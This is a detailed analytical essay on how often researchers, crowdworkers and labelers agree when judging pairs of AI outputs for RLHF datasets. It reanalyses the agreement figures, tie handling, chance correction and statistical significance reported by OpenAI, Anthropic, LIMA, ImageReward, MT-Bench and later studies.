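Bai and colleagues also compared both groups with their reward models on the same examples. The models agreed most with the crowdworkers, whose choices they were trained to predict. But the largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

A reward model trained only on crowdworkers' labels can agree with researchers more often than a single crowdworker does, if it learns what the crowdworkers have in common and doesn't copy all of their individual mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crowdworkers as a group lean toward one reply in every comparison. A single crowdworker picks that reply 80 percent of the time, the reward model 85 percent, and a researcher 72 percent, all independently of each other. Then the crowdworker and the researcher agree on 63 percent of comparisons, the model and the researcher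 on 65 percent, and the model and the crowdworker on 71 percent. Anthropic's results have the same order, though the model in this example was trained without any researchers' labels. Majority labels had a similar effect in OpenAI's 2020 study.

The 320 examples may not be typical. The reward models' accuracy was several percent lower on them than on the full test set, and Bai and colleagues suspect the subsample was poor. If these examples were harder than average, or labeled more carelessly, 63 percent understates how often researchers and crowdworkers would agree on the whole dataset. A drop of four or five points on 320 examples is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

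A chart in the paper plots agreement rates between researchers, crowdworkers and a reward model on these examples. Neither its caption nor the text gives a rate of agreement between two researchers.

### How to cite the two papers

Anthropic's 63 percent can't replace the missing rate, because we can infer very little about how often researchers agree with each other from how often they agree with labelers. If two researchers each match a crowdworker on 63 percent of two-way comparisons, they could agree with each other on anywhere from 26 to 100 percent. They agree on every comparison if they differ from the crowdworker on the same 37 percent, since there is only one other reply to choose. They agree on only 26 percent if they never differ from the crowdworker on the same comparison, since they then disagree with each other on the other 74 percent.

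Later papers have nevertheless confused which groups were compared. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that Anthropic saw a lower agreement rate of 63 percent "among their annotators", and that OpenAI had screened for annotators who agreed "with each other (76%)". But the 63 percent is the agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. InstructGPT's screening measured labelers' agreement with researchers, and 76 percent matches neither its cutoff nor its measured rates. The comparison implies that Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with one another less often than OpenAI's labelers did, but the 63 percent figure is not evidence for this.

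A milder case is *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically. Three PhD students labeled 300 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, and any two of them agreed on between 77 and 80 percent. *TaP* presents this as better than the 60 to 75 percent "commonly reported in prior work", citing both 2022 papers and a third. Anthropic's figure falls at the low end of that range, but it seems a poor benchmark for the students because it doesn't measure agreement between people doing the same job. InstructGPT's labelers are a better comparison, and the held-out group's agreement rate of 77.3 percent is already above the range.

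*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is more careful. It gives a range of 63 to 77 percent for the 2020 study and the two 2022 papers, and says the range covers both annotator-annotator and annotator-researcher agreement. Readers still can't tell which kind of agreement lies at which end, and might not realize that the 2020 study also measured agreement between researchers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) makes clear in one sentence who is being compared, giving 63 percent for agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers and 72.6 percent for agreement among InstructGPT's training labelers.

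Stiennon and colleagues' 73 percent is a better citation for a researcher-researcher rate than either 2022 paper, though the citation should mention that the figure comes from pairs of Reddit summaries written by a single model.

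## Which later datasets and evaluations report agreement among researchers or authors?

Since 2020, at least two projects have published how often two researchers agree with each other. They agreed 78 percent of the time on chat replies in one project and 71 percent of the time on generated images in the other, compared with 73 percent on summaries at OpenAI. Other teams have published similar figures, but these are for graduate students, in-house experts, or researchers paired with labelers.

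### Authors who labeled the same items

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a language model can perform without RLHF. They trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, without comparisons or a reward model. To evaluate it, they showed crowdworkers a prompt with one reply from their model and one from another system, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Bard. The crowdworkers chose the better reply or answered that neither was significantly better.

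Zhou and colleagues measured agreement among authors and crowdworkers on a random set of 50 comparisons, giving half credit when only one person called a tie. Agreement was 78 percent between two authors, 81 percent between an author and a crowdworker, and 82 percent between two crowdworkers.

These three rates are too close to rank reliably. Each is based on 50 comparisons, so its standard error is up to 6 points, and the gap between 78 and 82 percent is two comparisons. Distinguishing true rates that close would take roughly 800 comparisons for each.

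Because of the half-credit rule, the score also doesn't show how often the authors picked opposite replies. If two authors labeled all 50 comparisons, they earned 39 points. They could have done so by picking the same reply 39 times and opposite replies 11 times, with no ties. Or they could have matched on 28 comparisons, with exactly one of them calling a tie on each of the other 22. If Zhou and colleagues had dropped ties, as OpenAI did in 2020, the authors would have scored 78 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second.

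Chance agreement is easier to handle. Two people who each call a tie with frequency *t*, and otherwise choose at random, earn on average

$$\frac{(1-t)^2}{2} + t^2 + \frac{2t(1-t)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t^2}{2}$$

The first term comes from picking the same reply, the second from both calling a tie, and the third from the half points. Even if people call a tie on a third of comparisons, the chance level is only 56 percent. Corrected for chance, the authors' agreement is therefore between 0.50 and 0.56, compared with 0.46 for OpenAI's researchers in 2020.

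Each LIMA comparison was between two different systems, while OpenAI's 73 percent comes from pairs of summaries by a single model, which probably differed less. LIMA's higher agreement therefore doesn't mean its authors were more consistent than OpenAI's researchers.

The authors had also written 230 of the 300 test prompts and 200 of the training replies. They wrote those replies in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, so an author might well have recognized LIMA's style. Two authors who both liked that style would agree more often. Zhou and colleagues mention in a footnote that the authors who wrote training prompts and those who wrote test prompts had been in contact and shared some assumptions. If any of this raised agreement among the authors, it was still no higher than agreement among the crowdworkers.

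GPT-4 also labeled the comparisons, agreeing with an author 79 percent of the time and with a crowdworker 78 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but with only 50 comparisons, GPT-4's true agreement rate could also be several points lower than people's.

The other researcher-researcher rate comes from images. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained a reward model for pictures that AI systems generate from text. Hired labelers ranked four to nine images for each prompt, and the team split the rankings into pairs. It then measured agreement on 40 separate prompts, which gave 778 pairs:

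| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two researchers | 71.2 ± 11.1% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 65.3 ± 8.5% |
| Two labelers | 65.3 ± 5.6% |
| A researcher and the labelers' majority label | 73.4 ± 6.2% |
| A labeler and the labelers' majority label | 53.9 ± 5.8% |

The researchers here are probably the authors, because elsewhere the paper uses "researcher annotation" to mean labels the authors made. Their chance-corrected agreement with each other is 0.42, assuming every comparison had two possible answers.

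Neither the table's caption nor the surrounding text defines the margins. They are too wide to be standard errors for 778 independent pairs, which would be about 1.6 points. They may show how much the rate varied between prompts, since a rate measured on each prompt's roughly 19 pairs would vary by about 10 points by chance alone. In that case, the average over 40 prompts is accurate to about two points. But if the margins show how much the rate varied between pairs of researchers, some pairs of researchers agreed far more often than others.

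The last row of the table is hard to believe. On any comparison, most labelers are in the majority by definition, so a labeler should match the majority at least as often as two labelers match each other. In the table, a labeler matches the majority 53.9 percent of the time but matches another labeler 65.3 percent of the time. Evenly split votes could explain this if Xu and colleagues counted them as mismatches, but that would also have lowered the researchers' rate, which is 73.4 percent. The row may contain an error or come from a different calculation. It doesn't directly affect the 71.2 percent figure, but it is a reason to treat the whole table with some caution.

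Ties are a smaller complication. Labelers sorted the images into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two images per slot. A labeler ranking nine images has to tie four pairs, even with a clear preference within each pair. The agreement rate depends slightly on how the team treated these ties.

Two researchers disagreed on more than a quarter of the image pairs, even though the image labelers had detailed rules and visible mistakes to guide them. Under the rules, for example, a realistic and harmless image should in most cases beat one that matches the prompt more closely. About a fifth of the images showed a faulty body, such as one with an extra limb.

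### Researchers compared only with labelers

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found. Labelers made around 21,500 comparisons between two answers to the same question. In the full procedure, a labeler rated how trustworthy each answer's references were, marked how well they supported each claim, and then judged which answer was more useful overall. For most of the project, every step except the final judgment was optional in nine out of ten comparisons. Labelers only had to judge whether a claim was common knowledge or had a reliable reference behind it, and did not have to research the facts themselves.

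The researchers completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every labeler. A researcher and a labeler agreed 74 percent of the time, and two labelers agreed 73 percent. Both rates count half an agreement when only one of the two people was neutral.

Nakano and colleagues report no agreement rate between two researchers for this check. Measuring one would have required a second researcher to repeat the 100 comparisons, which at about ten minutes each is roughly 17 hours of work. That is little next to the roughly 3,600 hours that labelers must have spent on the full dataset, but it is a lot to ask of a researcher for one number in an appendix, which may be partly why these rates are so scarce.

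WebGPT and LIMA treat ties the same way, so their agreement rates can be compared. LIMA's rates are 7 points higher between a researcher and a labeler, and 9 points higher between two labelers. LIMA's pairs may have been easier to judge because they came from different systems, while WebGPT's answers all came from versions of one model family. The samples are also so small that a 7-point gap is only about one standard error.

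### Graduate students and other academics

*TaP* recruited three PhD students, all native Chinese speakers interested in computer science, to label independently. Their labels show how well people with research training agree, but not how well the people who designed the task and wrote its instructions do.

The students' exact agreement rates were 76.67, 78.67 and 80.00 percent, or 230, 236 and 240 matches out of 300. The calculation therefore included every comparison and apparently counted a tie as a third answer. This rule is stricter than OpenAI's in 2020, because a student who called a tie matched only another student who also called a tie. Corrected for chance with three possible answers, the students' agreement is between 0.65 and 0.70. If they almost never called a tie, it is better to correct for two possible answers, which lowers the figure to between 0.53 and 0.60.

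However, the students probably had easier comparisons. The project collected replies from 65 language models, the largest several hundred times the size of the smallest. To get replies that were unlike each other, it grouped the replies to each prompt into five clusters by similarity and kept one from each. It always kept GPT-4's reply, so four of the ten possible pairs compared GPT-4 with another model, sometimes a much weaker one.

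Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether automatic scoring systems favor typical-looking pictures over accurate ones. One prompt calls for an animal by a pond and a single small branch in the background. The accurate image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. Six people, including PhD researchers, a postdoctoral researcher and people with master's degrees, labeled 900 such pairs, with a tie option. At least three of them were not authors, since the paper has three authors.

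Roy and colleagues report quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for answers that have an order. It is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average penalty observed}}{\text{average penalty expected by chance}}$$

The penalty grows with the square of the distance between two answers. A tie sits halfway between the two images, so the penalty is 1 when two people pick opposite images and ¼ when one picks an image and the other chooses a tie. Agreement scores for the 15 pairs of people ranged from 0.405 to 0.874. Roy and colleagues give the mean as 0.681, which matches the average of their figures for animals, objects and people, but the scores for the 15 pairs average 0.691.

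Most of the low scores come from pairs that include the fourth annotator. Those five pairs average 0.56, and the other ten average 0.76. The highest score among the five, 0.645, is below the lowest among the ten, 0.648. A study with only two of these annotators might have reported 0.41 or 0.87, depending on the pair.

These scores look much higher than the chance-corrected figures for LIMA and ImageReward, but Roy and colleagues set a different task, telling people to ignore realism and beauty and judge only whether an image matched the prompt. Whether a picture contains one branch, for example, is close to a question of fact. The majority chose the accurate image in 82 to 91 percent of pairs, depending on the subject.

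Raw agreement must have been higher still. Suppose nobody called a tie and each person chose the accurate image 86 percent of the time. Two people would then match on 76 percent of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.68 would imply raw agreement of about 92 percent. Kappa also depends on how a team names the options. If Roy and colleagues had recorded the same choices as "left image" and "right image", with the images in random order, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa about 0.85.

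### In-house experts at Baichuan

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that two groups of labelers agreed about 70 percent of the time. The main text calls one group "domain experts," which a reader could easily take to mean researchers, but the appendix describes them as highly educated in-house annotators who had gone through several rounds of training. The other group was hired from the general public.

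Both groups judged 209 pairs of replies from one model made by the Chinese company Baichuan. They rated the first reply in each pair as better than, the same as, or worse than the second. The groups gave the same answer on 70 percent of the pairs and picked opposite winners on 4.5 percent. On the remaining 25.5 percent, one group picked a winner and the other rated the replies the same.

Yan and colleagues also report 77 percent agreement on "G/B samples", meaning pairs that people marked as good or bad rather than the same. This rate still includes ties, because the groups picked opposite winners on only 6.5 percent of these pairs, so one group must have answered "same" on the remaining 16.5 percent. Among pairs where both groups named a winner, they agreed on about 92 percent (77 out of 83.5).

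Yan and colleagues cite these results as evidence that disagreement between annotators remains a significant problem for RLHF. The groups did often answer differently, but they rarely preferred opposite replies. They mostly disagreed about whether either reply was better, as the two annotators in the 2025 image benchmark did.

The paper's main text also reports 64 percent agreement between the experts and an AI judge, and describes this as a drop from the 70 percent. The 64 percent comes from 85 examples that the team picked mainly because the experts and the external annotators had disagreed on them. On the same examples, the AI judge agreed with the external annotators only 44 percent of the time. Agreement is expected to be lower on such a sample, so the difference between 70 and 64 percent isn't evidence that the AI judge is less reliable than the external annotators.

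### What range the figures support

The later results, by who labeled the items:

| Study | Items | Ties | Two researchers | Researcher and labeler | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 50 pairs of chat replies | Half credit | 78% | 81% | 82%, two crowdworkers |
| Xu and colleagues | 778 pairs of images, from 40 prompts | Possible in the rankings | 71.2% | 65.3% | 65.3%, two labelers |
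| Nakano and colleagues | About 100 pairs of answers | Half credit | – | 74% | 73%, two labelers |
| *TaP* | 300 pairs of chat replies | Apparently a third answer | – | – | 77–80%, two PhD students |
| Roy and colleagues | 900 pairs of images | Partial penalty | – | – | Kappa 0.41–0.87, two academics or graduates |
| Yan and colleagues | 209 pairs of chat replies | A third answer | – | – | 70%, in-house and external annotators |

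Only the first two rows show how often researchers agree with each other. Together with OpenAI's 73 percent from 2020, they give a range of 71 to 78 percent for choices between two outputs, excluding OpenAI's 2019 rates, which are for choices among four. After correction for chance, agreement in all four projects falls between 0.42 and 0.56, although they cover book excerpts, Reddit posts, chat replies and images.

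That range is surprisingly narrow, which may be partly due to chance. Two of the four projects' agreement rates are based on 100 or fewer items per task, and the 2020 rate is probably based on only about 120.

The evidence suggests that two researchers choosing between two outputs of ordinary difficulty agree a little over 70 to just under 80 percent of the time. The range people often cite for preference labels, 65 to 77 percent, is still a reasonable rough guide to researchers' agreement on two-way comparisons. The only average outside it is LIMA's 78 percent, which is one point above the range and has a standard error of up to six points. But neither end of the range is researchers' average agreement with each other. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the 65 percent is researchers' agreement on only the hardest pairs, and the 77 percent is agreement between labelers and researchers.

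Agreement in some other groups falls outside this range. LIMA's crowdworkers and two of the three pairs of students in *TaP* agreed more than 77 percent of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

New projects use agreement ranges to show that their labels are good, as *TaP* does with its range of 60 to 75 percent. *TaP* treats ties more strictly, which makes agreement harder to reach, but it also deliberately varies the replies, which makes agreement easier. The percentages don't show which effect is larger. A fairer test would be to have the same students label a few hundred comparisons from an older public dataset, such as OpenAI's Reddit summaries, and see whether they agree more often than the original labelers did.

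## Do researchers agree with each other more than with labelers?

In OpenAI's 2019 study, researchers agreed with each other much more than with labelers. The gap has been small in studies since then, and in some of them researchers agreed more with labelers than with each other.

A fair comparison measures researchers' agreement with each other and with labelers on the same items, because changing the items can affect agreement more than changing the people. This excludes WebGPT, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, whose papers don't report a researcher-researcher rate for their own items. Five projects remain: OpenAI's two summarization studies, LIMA, ImageReward and the chat benchmark MT-Bench.

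In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes on which of two models answered a question better. Each of the 80 questions had a follow-up, which people judged as a second turn. The labelers were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, who earned $20 for judging 20 questions. Some of the authors also voted, and the paper reports their agreement separately.

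In this table, the figures in parentheses are corrected for chance. Differences are in percentage points of raw agreement, and a positive difference means researchers agreed more with each other than with labelers.

| Study and items | Options and ties | Two researchers | A researcher and a labeler | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | Four, no ties | 62 ± 5% (0.49) | 44 ± 5% (0.25) | +18 |
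| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Four, no ties | 61 ± 5% (0.48) | 38 ± 5% (0.17) | +23 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two, ties left out | 73 ± 4% (0.46) | 77 ± 2% (0.54) | −4 |
| Zhou and colleagues, chat replies | Two, half credit for ties | 78% (0.50–0.56) | 81% (0.57–0.62) | −3 |
| Xu and colleagues, images | Two, some ties | 71.2% (0.42) | 65.3% (0.31) | +6 |
| Zheng and colleagues, first turn | Two, ties left out | 87% (0.74) | 83% (0.66) | +4 |
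| Zheng and colleagues, second turn | Two, ties left out | 87% (0.74) | 86% (0.72) | +1 |

"The same items" is not quite accurate for some rows. In MT-Bench, for example, the authors' 87 percent on the first turn is based on 31 votes and the 83 percent on 262, so the two rates draw on the same questions but can't cover exactly the same comparisons.

### What changed between 2019 and 2020

On Reddit summaries, corrected agreement between two researchers barely changed from 2019 to 2020, while agreement between labelers and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. This suggests that the researchers judged about as consistently as before and the labelers' judgments moved closer to theirs.

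The levels are hard to compare across the two years, though, because OpenAI changed the number of options, the treatment of ties, the posts and the model. Leaving out ties usually raises agreement, but a fall in consistency or a harder set of pairs could have offset that rise and kept the researchers' figure flat. The change of −0.02 also has a standard error of about 0.10, so a true rise or fall of 0.2 would fit the data.

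Comparing the gap within each study is safer, because both of a study's rates use the same options and the same treatment of ties. On Reddit summaries, researchers agreed with each other 0.31 more than with labelers in 2019 and 0.08 less in 2020. This change of 0.39 is too large to attribute to chance, with a standard error of about 0.13 if the rates are independent. The published figures don't separate the effect of better labelers from that of the new format, but I would expect a format change alone to move both rates, and only one moved.

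### Whether the four-point difference in 2020 is real

The 2020 figures seem to show labelers agreeing with researchers more than researchers agree with each other. To test this, divide the difference by its standard error. The result, called *z*, has to exceed 1.96 for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level, which means that chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in twenty if the true rates were equal. If the ± values are standard errors,

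$$z = \frac{77 - 73}{\sqrt{2^2 + 4^2}} = 0.89$$

If they are 95 percent intervals, the standard errors are about half as large and *z* roughly doubles. The two readings also imply different sample sizes:

| Meaning of ± | *z* | Comparisons behind the 73 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.89 | About 120 |
| 95 percent interval | 1.75 | About 470 |

The difference is not significant on either reading of the error bars. Stiennon and colleagues write in a footnote that their error bars represent one standard error throughout the paper.

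The ±5 in the 2019 study is also consistent with one standard error, which is 4.9 points for a rate of 62 percent on 100 comparisons. A 95 percent interval would be ±9.5. If so, the 2019 gaps have *z* values of 2.5 for sentiment and 3.3 for summaries, and both are statistically significant.

The 2020 difference isn't statistically significant, but it may still be real. Its 95 percent interval runs from researchers agreeing 5 points more with each other to researchers agreeing 13 points more with labelers. About 120 comparisons are too few to show that labelers had become better than researchers at matching a researcher, but they reasonably support the weaker claim that a gap like the one in 2019 had disappeared.

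### Studies since 2020

The later matched cases also don't settle whether researchers agree more with each other or with labelers. LIMA's gap of 3 points on 50 comparisons is one and a half comparisons. In MT-Bench, authors agreed with each other on 87 percent of 31 votes, or 27. One more disagreement would have lowered that to 84 percent, close to the 83 percent agreement between authors and labelers. The direction also depends on how ties are counted. When Zheng and colleagues count a tie as a third answer, authors agree with each other more than with labelers on the first turn (69 percent against 65) but slightly less on the second (67 against 68).

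In MT-Bench, when a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the voting page showed GPT-4's reasoning and offered a chance to change the vote. People were willing to change it about a third of the time. If the published rates include changed votes, some of the agreement between people comes from people switching to GPT-4's choice.

ImageReward has the largest gap since 2019, at 5.9 points, but doesn't define the ± margins on its agreement rates. If they are standard deviations across the 40 prompts, *z* is about 2.7 and the gap is statistically significant, but if they are standard errors, *z* is 0.4 and it isn't.

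Two other studies compare graduate students with the users of a public website, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Neither identifies the students as members of the research team, so the table leaves the studies out, but they are relevant to why a gap might appear. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, three PhD students relabeled 100 comparisons that users had voted on. Without ties, the students agreed with each other 77 percent of the time and with users 72 percent. With ties, the rates were 59 and 56 percent.

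*Chatbot Arena* (2024) had two graduate students at Berkeley label 160 text comparisons:

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Two students | Student 1 and users | Student 2 and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 89.8% | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.1% |

In comparisons against Llama-2-13B, the students agreed with each other much more than with the users. In comparisons against GPT-3.5-Turbo, Student 2 agreed with the users more than with the other student. The study attributes the gap mostly to users making mistakes or missing factual errors. That is plausible, but the students had instructions to check facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Labelers with the same instructions might have closed much of the gap.

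*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a recent reanalysis of MT-Bench, seems instead to show a large difference between authors and labelers. On 246 items where neither group was internally split, the authors' majority label differed from the labelers' 30.5 percent of the time, and the two groups named opposite winners on 8.5 percent of the items. Jha attributes this to who does the labeling. But two MT-Bench labelers also give different answers 33 to 37 percent of the time when ties count, so the 30.5 percent figure doesn't by itself show that authors judge differently. Jha's items are probably easier than average, which makes the comparison less clear. Most of them probably have only one author's vote anyway, since Zheng and colleagues report just 49 author-author votes per turn.

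Such figures can depend heavily on how split votes within a group are resolved. In MultiPref, Jha's other dataset, experts and crowdworkers name opposite winners on between 2.5 and 29.8 percent of comparisons, depending on the rule used.

### Labelers who stayed because they agreed

OpenAI's 2020 comparison also favors the labelers. The team kept new labelers only if they agreed with the researchers often enough, and it later fired the lowest performers. The 77 percent agreement between labelers and researchers therefore comes from labelers whom OpenAI had selected partly for that agreement. OpenAI didn't remove researchers for disagreeing with each other, so the 73 percent agreement among researchers doesn't reflect the same kind of selection.

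Selection works partly because some candidates do judge more like the researchers than others, but some of its apparent effect may be luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every candidate would agree with the researchers 73 percent of the time in the long run. If the team tests each candidate on 50 comparisons and keeps the better-scoring half, those who stay will have an average test score of about 78 percent. On new comparisons, their average will fall back to 73 percent.

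Luck alone produces that five-point gap, which is slightly larger than the one OpenAI found. Reporting agreement only on comparisons labeled after the hiring decisions would remove the gap due to luck, but Stiennon and colleagues don't say whether the comparisons behind the 77 percent came before or after those decisions. Firing people throughout the project makes the problem harder to avoid, because the same check can be used both to measure agreement and to decide whom to let go.

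Selecting labelers this way was reasonable for OpenAI, which wanted labels that matched its researchers' judgment, but it means the result doesn't carry over to labelers in general. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly note that the rate at which InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other was measured after a screening that favored people who agreed with researchers.

Scale filtered the 2019 labelers differently, mostly judging them against its own trusted labelers, so they could keep their jobs while disagreeing with OpenAI. Part of the rise from 0.17 to 0.54 may therefore come from which labelers stayed, rather than from changes in how individuals labeled. But selection can't fully explain the small gaps since 2019. LIMA's paper describes no such filter for its crowdworkers, and they agreed with authors about as often as the authors agreed with each other.

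### A few people and many judgments

The researchers in these studies are also few and unusual. OpenAI's researchers in 2020, for example, shared an employer and had written the labeling instructions themselves. James warns that homogeneous groups of experts may agree closely while amplifying their shared biases. Researchers from different labs might well agree less. The researchers' similarity would skew the comparison in the opposite direction from the selection of labelers, and nobody has measured either effect.

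Repeated judgments by the same people create a separate problem, because the usual standard error counts every comparison as fresh evidence. If some pairs of researchers agree more than others, the standard error of the average rate is closer to

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n} + \frac{s^2}{m}}$$

Here *A* is the agreement rate, *n* is the number of comparisons, *m* is the number of separate pairs of researchers who split the comparisons equally, and *s* is the standard deviation of the true agreement rate across pairs. The first term shrinks as researchers label more comparisons, but the second shrinks only when more researchers take part.

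For 120 comparisons at 73 percent agreement, the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.1 points. If *s*, the standard deviation in agreement between pairs of people, is 5 points, the standard error rises to 5.0 points with three pairs and 6.4 with one. The 5 points is a guess, but a plausible one, because kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 across pairs in the 2026 study of typical-looking pictures, where six academics and graduates labeled the same images.

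One remedy is to resample whole groups of judgments when calculating an interval. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, does this for agreement between an automated judge and people. The judge matched 72.4 percent of 2,990 clear human preferences, and resampling whole tasks gave a 95 percent interval of 70.7 to 74.1. Treating every preference as independent would have given 70.8 to 74.0, so grouping by task made almost no difference. Grouping by person matters more for agreement between researchers, but resampling works poorly with only three or four people.

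### How many comparisons would detect a real gap

Suppose the true rates really are 73 percent between researchers and 77 percent between researchers and labelers. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference, a study with separate samples for the two rates needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.73 \times 0.27 + 0.77 \times 0.23}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}840$$

comparisons for each rate. That is about 15 times as many as OpenAI probably had for its researchers. With half as many, the study would miss the gap about as often as it found it.

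A better design gives every comparison to two researchers, Ann and Ben, and one labeler. Each comparison has only two outputs, so when Ben and the labeler pick different ones, Ann has to side with one of them. If she sides with the labeler more than half the time, she agrees with the labeler more often than with Ben. For example, if researchers' true rate of agreement is 77 percent with labelers and 73 percent with each other, Ben and the labeler disagree on 23 percent of comparisons, and Ann sides with the labeler on about 59 percent of those.

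Detecting that takes about 1,130 comparisons, or 3,400 individual labels, while the design with separate samples needs roughly 7,400 labels. Both totals exclude ties and don't account for differences between people, so a real study would need more comparisons and should have several researchers take turns in Ann's and Ben's roles.

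## How accurate is a single label if researchers agree 73 percent of the time?

An agreement rate describes how often two people give the same label, but a reward model is usually trained on one person's label for each comparison. Estimating the accuracy of a single label from an agreement rate requires an assumption about why people disagree. The accuracies in this section are calculated from such assumptions rather than measured.

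### If every comparison has a right answer

Suppose one of the two outputs really is better. One person picks it with probability *p*, another picks it with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The same equation can take a more useful form:

$$2A - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

The left side is chance-corrected agreement for two options. Each factor on the right is one person's accuracy on the same scale, where a guesser scores 0 and someone who is always right scores 1.

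OpenAI's researchers agreed 73 percent of the time in 2020, which is 0.46 after correcting for chance agreement. If they were equally accurate, 2*p* − 1 is √0.46, or 0.68, so each researcher's probability of labeling a comparison correctly, *p*, is 0.84. Each researcher is then wrong on 16 percent of comparisons, but two researchers disagree on 27 percent, because a mistake by either one usually causes a disagreement.

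The 73 percent agreement rate has a standard error of 4 points, so the 84 percent accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, and any accuracy from 77 to 89 percent would fit. The estimate also assumes that both researchers are equally accurate. If one were always right, the other would be right 73 percent of the time. Adding a third person would help because it would give three pairwise agreement rates, enough to solve for each person's accuracy. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a general method for estimating each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answer, using the compiling of patient records as an example.

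Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, or 0.54 after correction. Dividing by the researchers' 0.68 gives 0.80, which implies that the labelers were right 90 percent of the time. This doesn't show that they were more accurate than the researchers, because the difference between 77 and 73 percent isn't statistically significant. The model also doesn't fit the rate at which labelers agreed with each other. Two labelers who are each right 90 percent of the time should agree on 82 percent of comparisons, but here they agreed on only 69 ± 2 percent. Calculating from the 69 percent instead gives the labelers an accuracy of 81 percent.

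### If people simply prefer different outputs

In the rival model, comparisons have no right answer. On each comparison, a share *m* of people prefer the more popular output and the rest prefer the other one. Two people chosen at random agree with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)². The best way to predict a new person's choice is to always name the more popular output, which is right with probability *m*.

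An average agreement rate of 73 percent doesn't determine the average *m*, because that depends on how much the split varies between comparisons. There are two extremes:

| How people split | Agreement between two people | Best possible prediction of one person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 84 to 16 on every comparison | 73% | 84% |
| Unanimous on 46% of comparisons, 50 to 50 on the other 54% | 73% | 73% |

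Every other mix falls in between. To see why, let *d* = 2*m* − 1, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Chance-corrected agreement is the average of *d*², and the best prediction, corrected in the same way, is the average of *d*. For numbers between 0 and 1,

$$\text{average of } d^2 \;\le\; \text{average of } d \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{average of } d^2}$$

so the average of *d* is between 0.46 and 0.68, and the best prediction is right between 73 and 84 percent of the time.

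Both models give 84 percent because the labels look the same whether everyone independently makes a mistake on 16 percent of comparisons or 16 percent of people sincerely prefer the other output on each one.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, study the other extreme, in which everyone agrees on easy items and flips a coin on hard ones. Chance-corrected agreement then estimates the share of easy items. In their example, two people agree on 900 of 1,000 items, so corrected agreement is 0.8. Two coin flips match half the time, so the 100 disagreements imply that about 100 of the 900 matches also happened by chance. By the same reasoning, at 73 percent agreement, 27 of every 73 matches happen by chance. If a dataset kept only the comparisons on which two researchers agreed, 37 percent of its labels would still be coin flips.

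The idea that people label hard items as if flipping a coin has some support. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman asked people to revisit passages they had marked as metaphors four to eight weeks earlier, and some took their markings back. But the two researchers also acknowledge that items may have more than two levels of difficulty.

### How much the split varies

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Two of the researchers independently labeled 204 pairs of answers from AI tutors. For each pair, they read a description of a student and picked the answer that student would prefer. They agreed 69.6 percent of the time, slightly less than the researchers in earlier two-way studies. The team had chosen pairs to cover an AI judge's whole range of confidence, so the sample included many close calls.

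The authors labeled without seeing the judge's output. Their agreement nevertheless rose with its confidence:

| Probability the AI judge gave its favorite | Comparisons | Authors' agreement | Agreement if people split as the judge predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 38 | 55% | 52% |
| 70% to just under 90% | 78 | 63% | 68% |
| 90% (the maximum) | 88 | 82% | 82% |

If people split the same way on every comparison, the authors would have agreed about equally often in each row. The top and bottom rows differ by about three standard errors, so the split clearly varied. The opposite extreme is also possible, where the top row consists mostly of unanimous comparisons and the bottom row mostly of toss-ups.

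The judge itself matched an author's choice 73.5 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than the authors matched each other. That need not mean it understood the students better than the authors did. With 69.6 percent agreement, the best possible predictor would match one author between 70 and 81 percent of the time, simply because it always names the more popular answer and a person sometimes doesn't. (The judge's lead over the authors is also within the margin of error.)

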